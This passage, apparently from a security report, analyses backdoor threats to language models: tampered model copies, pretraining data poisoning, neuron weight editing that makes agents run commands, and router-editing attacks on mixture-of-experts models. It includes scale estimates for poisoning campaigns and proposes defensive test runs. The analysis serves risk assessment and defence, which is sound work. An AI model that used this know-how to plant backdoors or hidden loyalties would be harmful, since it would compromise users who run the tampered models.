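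Someone who installs a modified copy of a model from a stranger also has to trust everyone who changed it. Fine-tuning tampering and direct weight editing are the most urgent threats for that user, because the attacker needs no access to any company. Securing particular copies of a published model still helps against tampering, because every copy is another file that somebody could have changed. RAND argues that securing them has no value once the model is published, but this is true only of theft, since everyone already has the weights.

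Zeng and colleagues advise users to prefer official, traceable releases and warn that popularity isn't evidence of safety. They want model hubs to show users a checkpoint's origin and audit status before allowing the download. These checks would miss an attack that corrupts an agent's stored memory or one of its plugins and leaves the weights untouched, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends recording the origin of those parts too.

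A corrupted copy of a model usually reaches far fewer people than a corrupted commercial service, but it can still harm anyone who runs it on a computer that stores their passwords.

### From 31 billion weights to trillions

Most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than those frontier developers sell. Few developers publish the size of their models, so the table uses the 5 trillion weights that Banerjee and Aarne assume in their example of a frontier model.

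| Finding | Largest model tested | How many times larger 5 trillion is |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents plant a gibberish backdoor | 13 billion | 385 |
| Pretraining poison makes a finished agent run a command | 4 billion | 1,250 |
| A few edited neurons produce a command | 31 billion | 161 |
| Training instils a narrow secret loyalty | 32 billion | 156 |
| A small share of bad fine-tuning data changes behaviour | 72 billion | 69 |

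The last row understates the evidence for fine-tuning tampering, because researchers have also changed the behaviour of GPT-4 and GPT-4o through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, but both were leading commercial products. No one has publicly tested the other routes on leading commercial models.

The case for pretraining poison is weaker than it looks, because it combines two results that nobody has shown together. Souly and colleagues scaled the corpus with the model, but mainly tested a payload that makes the model output gibberish. Hu and colleagues tested a dangerous payload on three smaller models, but all the models in their main comparison were trained on 100 billion tokens with the same share of poison. Their finding that larger models are more vulnerable therefore may not hold when the corpus grows too.

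The difference matters a great deal at frontier scale. If the command attack needs 0.1% of the data, then a corpus of 100 trillion tokens would require 100 billion poisoned tokens, or about 500 million documents of the length Hu's team used. No outsider could plant that many. If it needs a fixed number of documents, 500,000 might be enough. Planting those would still take a large campaign, but a state could do it.

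Weight editing has better prospects at larger scale. A larger model normally has more neurons, so an attacker should have more dormant ones to choose from, and the number needed depends on the length of the payload. But the three models that Zeng and colleagues edited all send every token through the same feed-forward neurons. Many of the largest models instead use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many groups of neurons. An edited neuron has no effect when the router doesn't choose its group.

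An attacker might get round this by editing the router as well. Zeng and colleagues cite BadMoE, a 2025 attack that plants backdoors in rarely used experts and changes the router to send triggered inputs to them. No one has tested whether Lazarus could do the same for an exact command.

Uncertainty about whether published results hold at full scale is a bigger problem for outsiders than for insiders. An engineer who can run the real model can try an edit, measure the result and start again. An outsider has to plant the text and wait perhaps a year for a model that may never show the effect. Defenders could settle the question for pretraining by adding a harmless trigger to a full-scale training run, as the developers of Gaperon and Apertus did with their open models. They would need to vary the number of poisoned documents, which those projects didn't do, and to test the finished agent as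 well as the base model.
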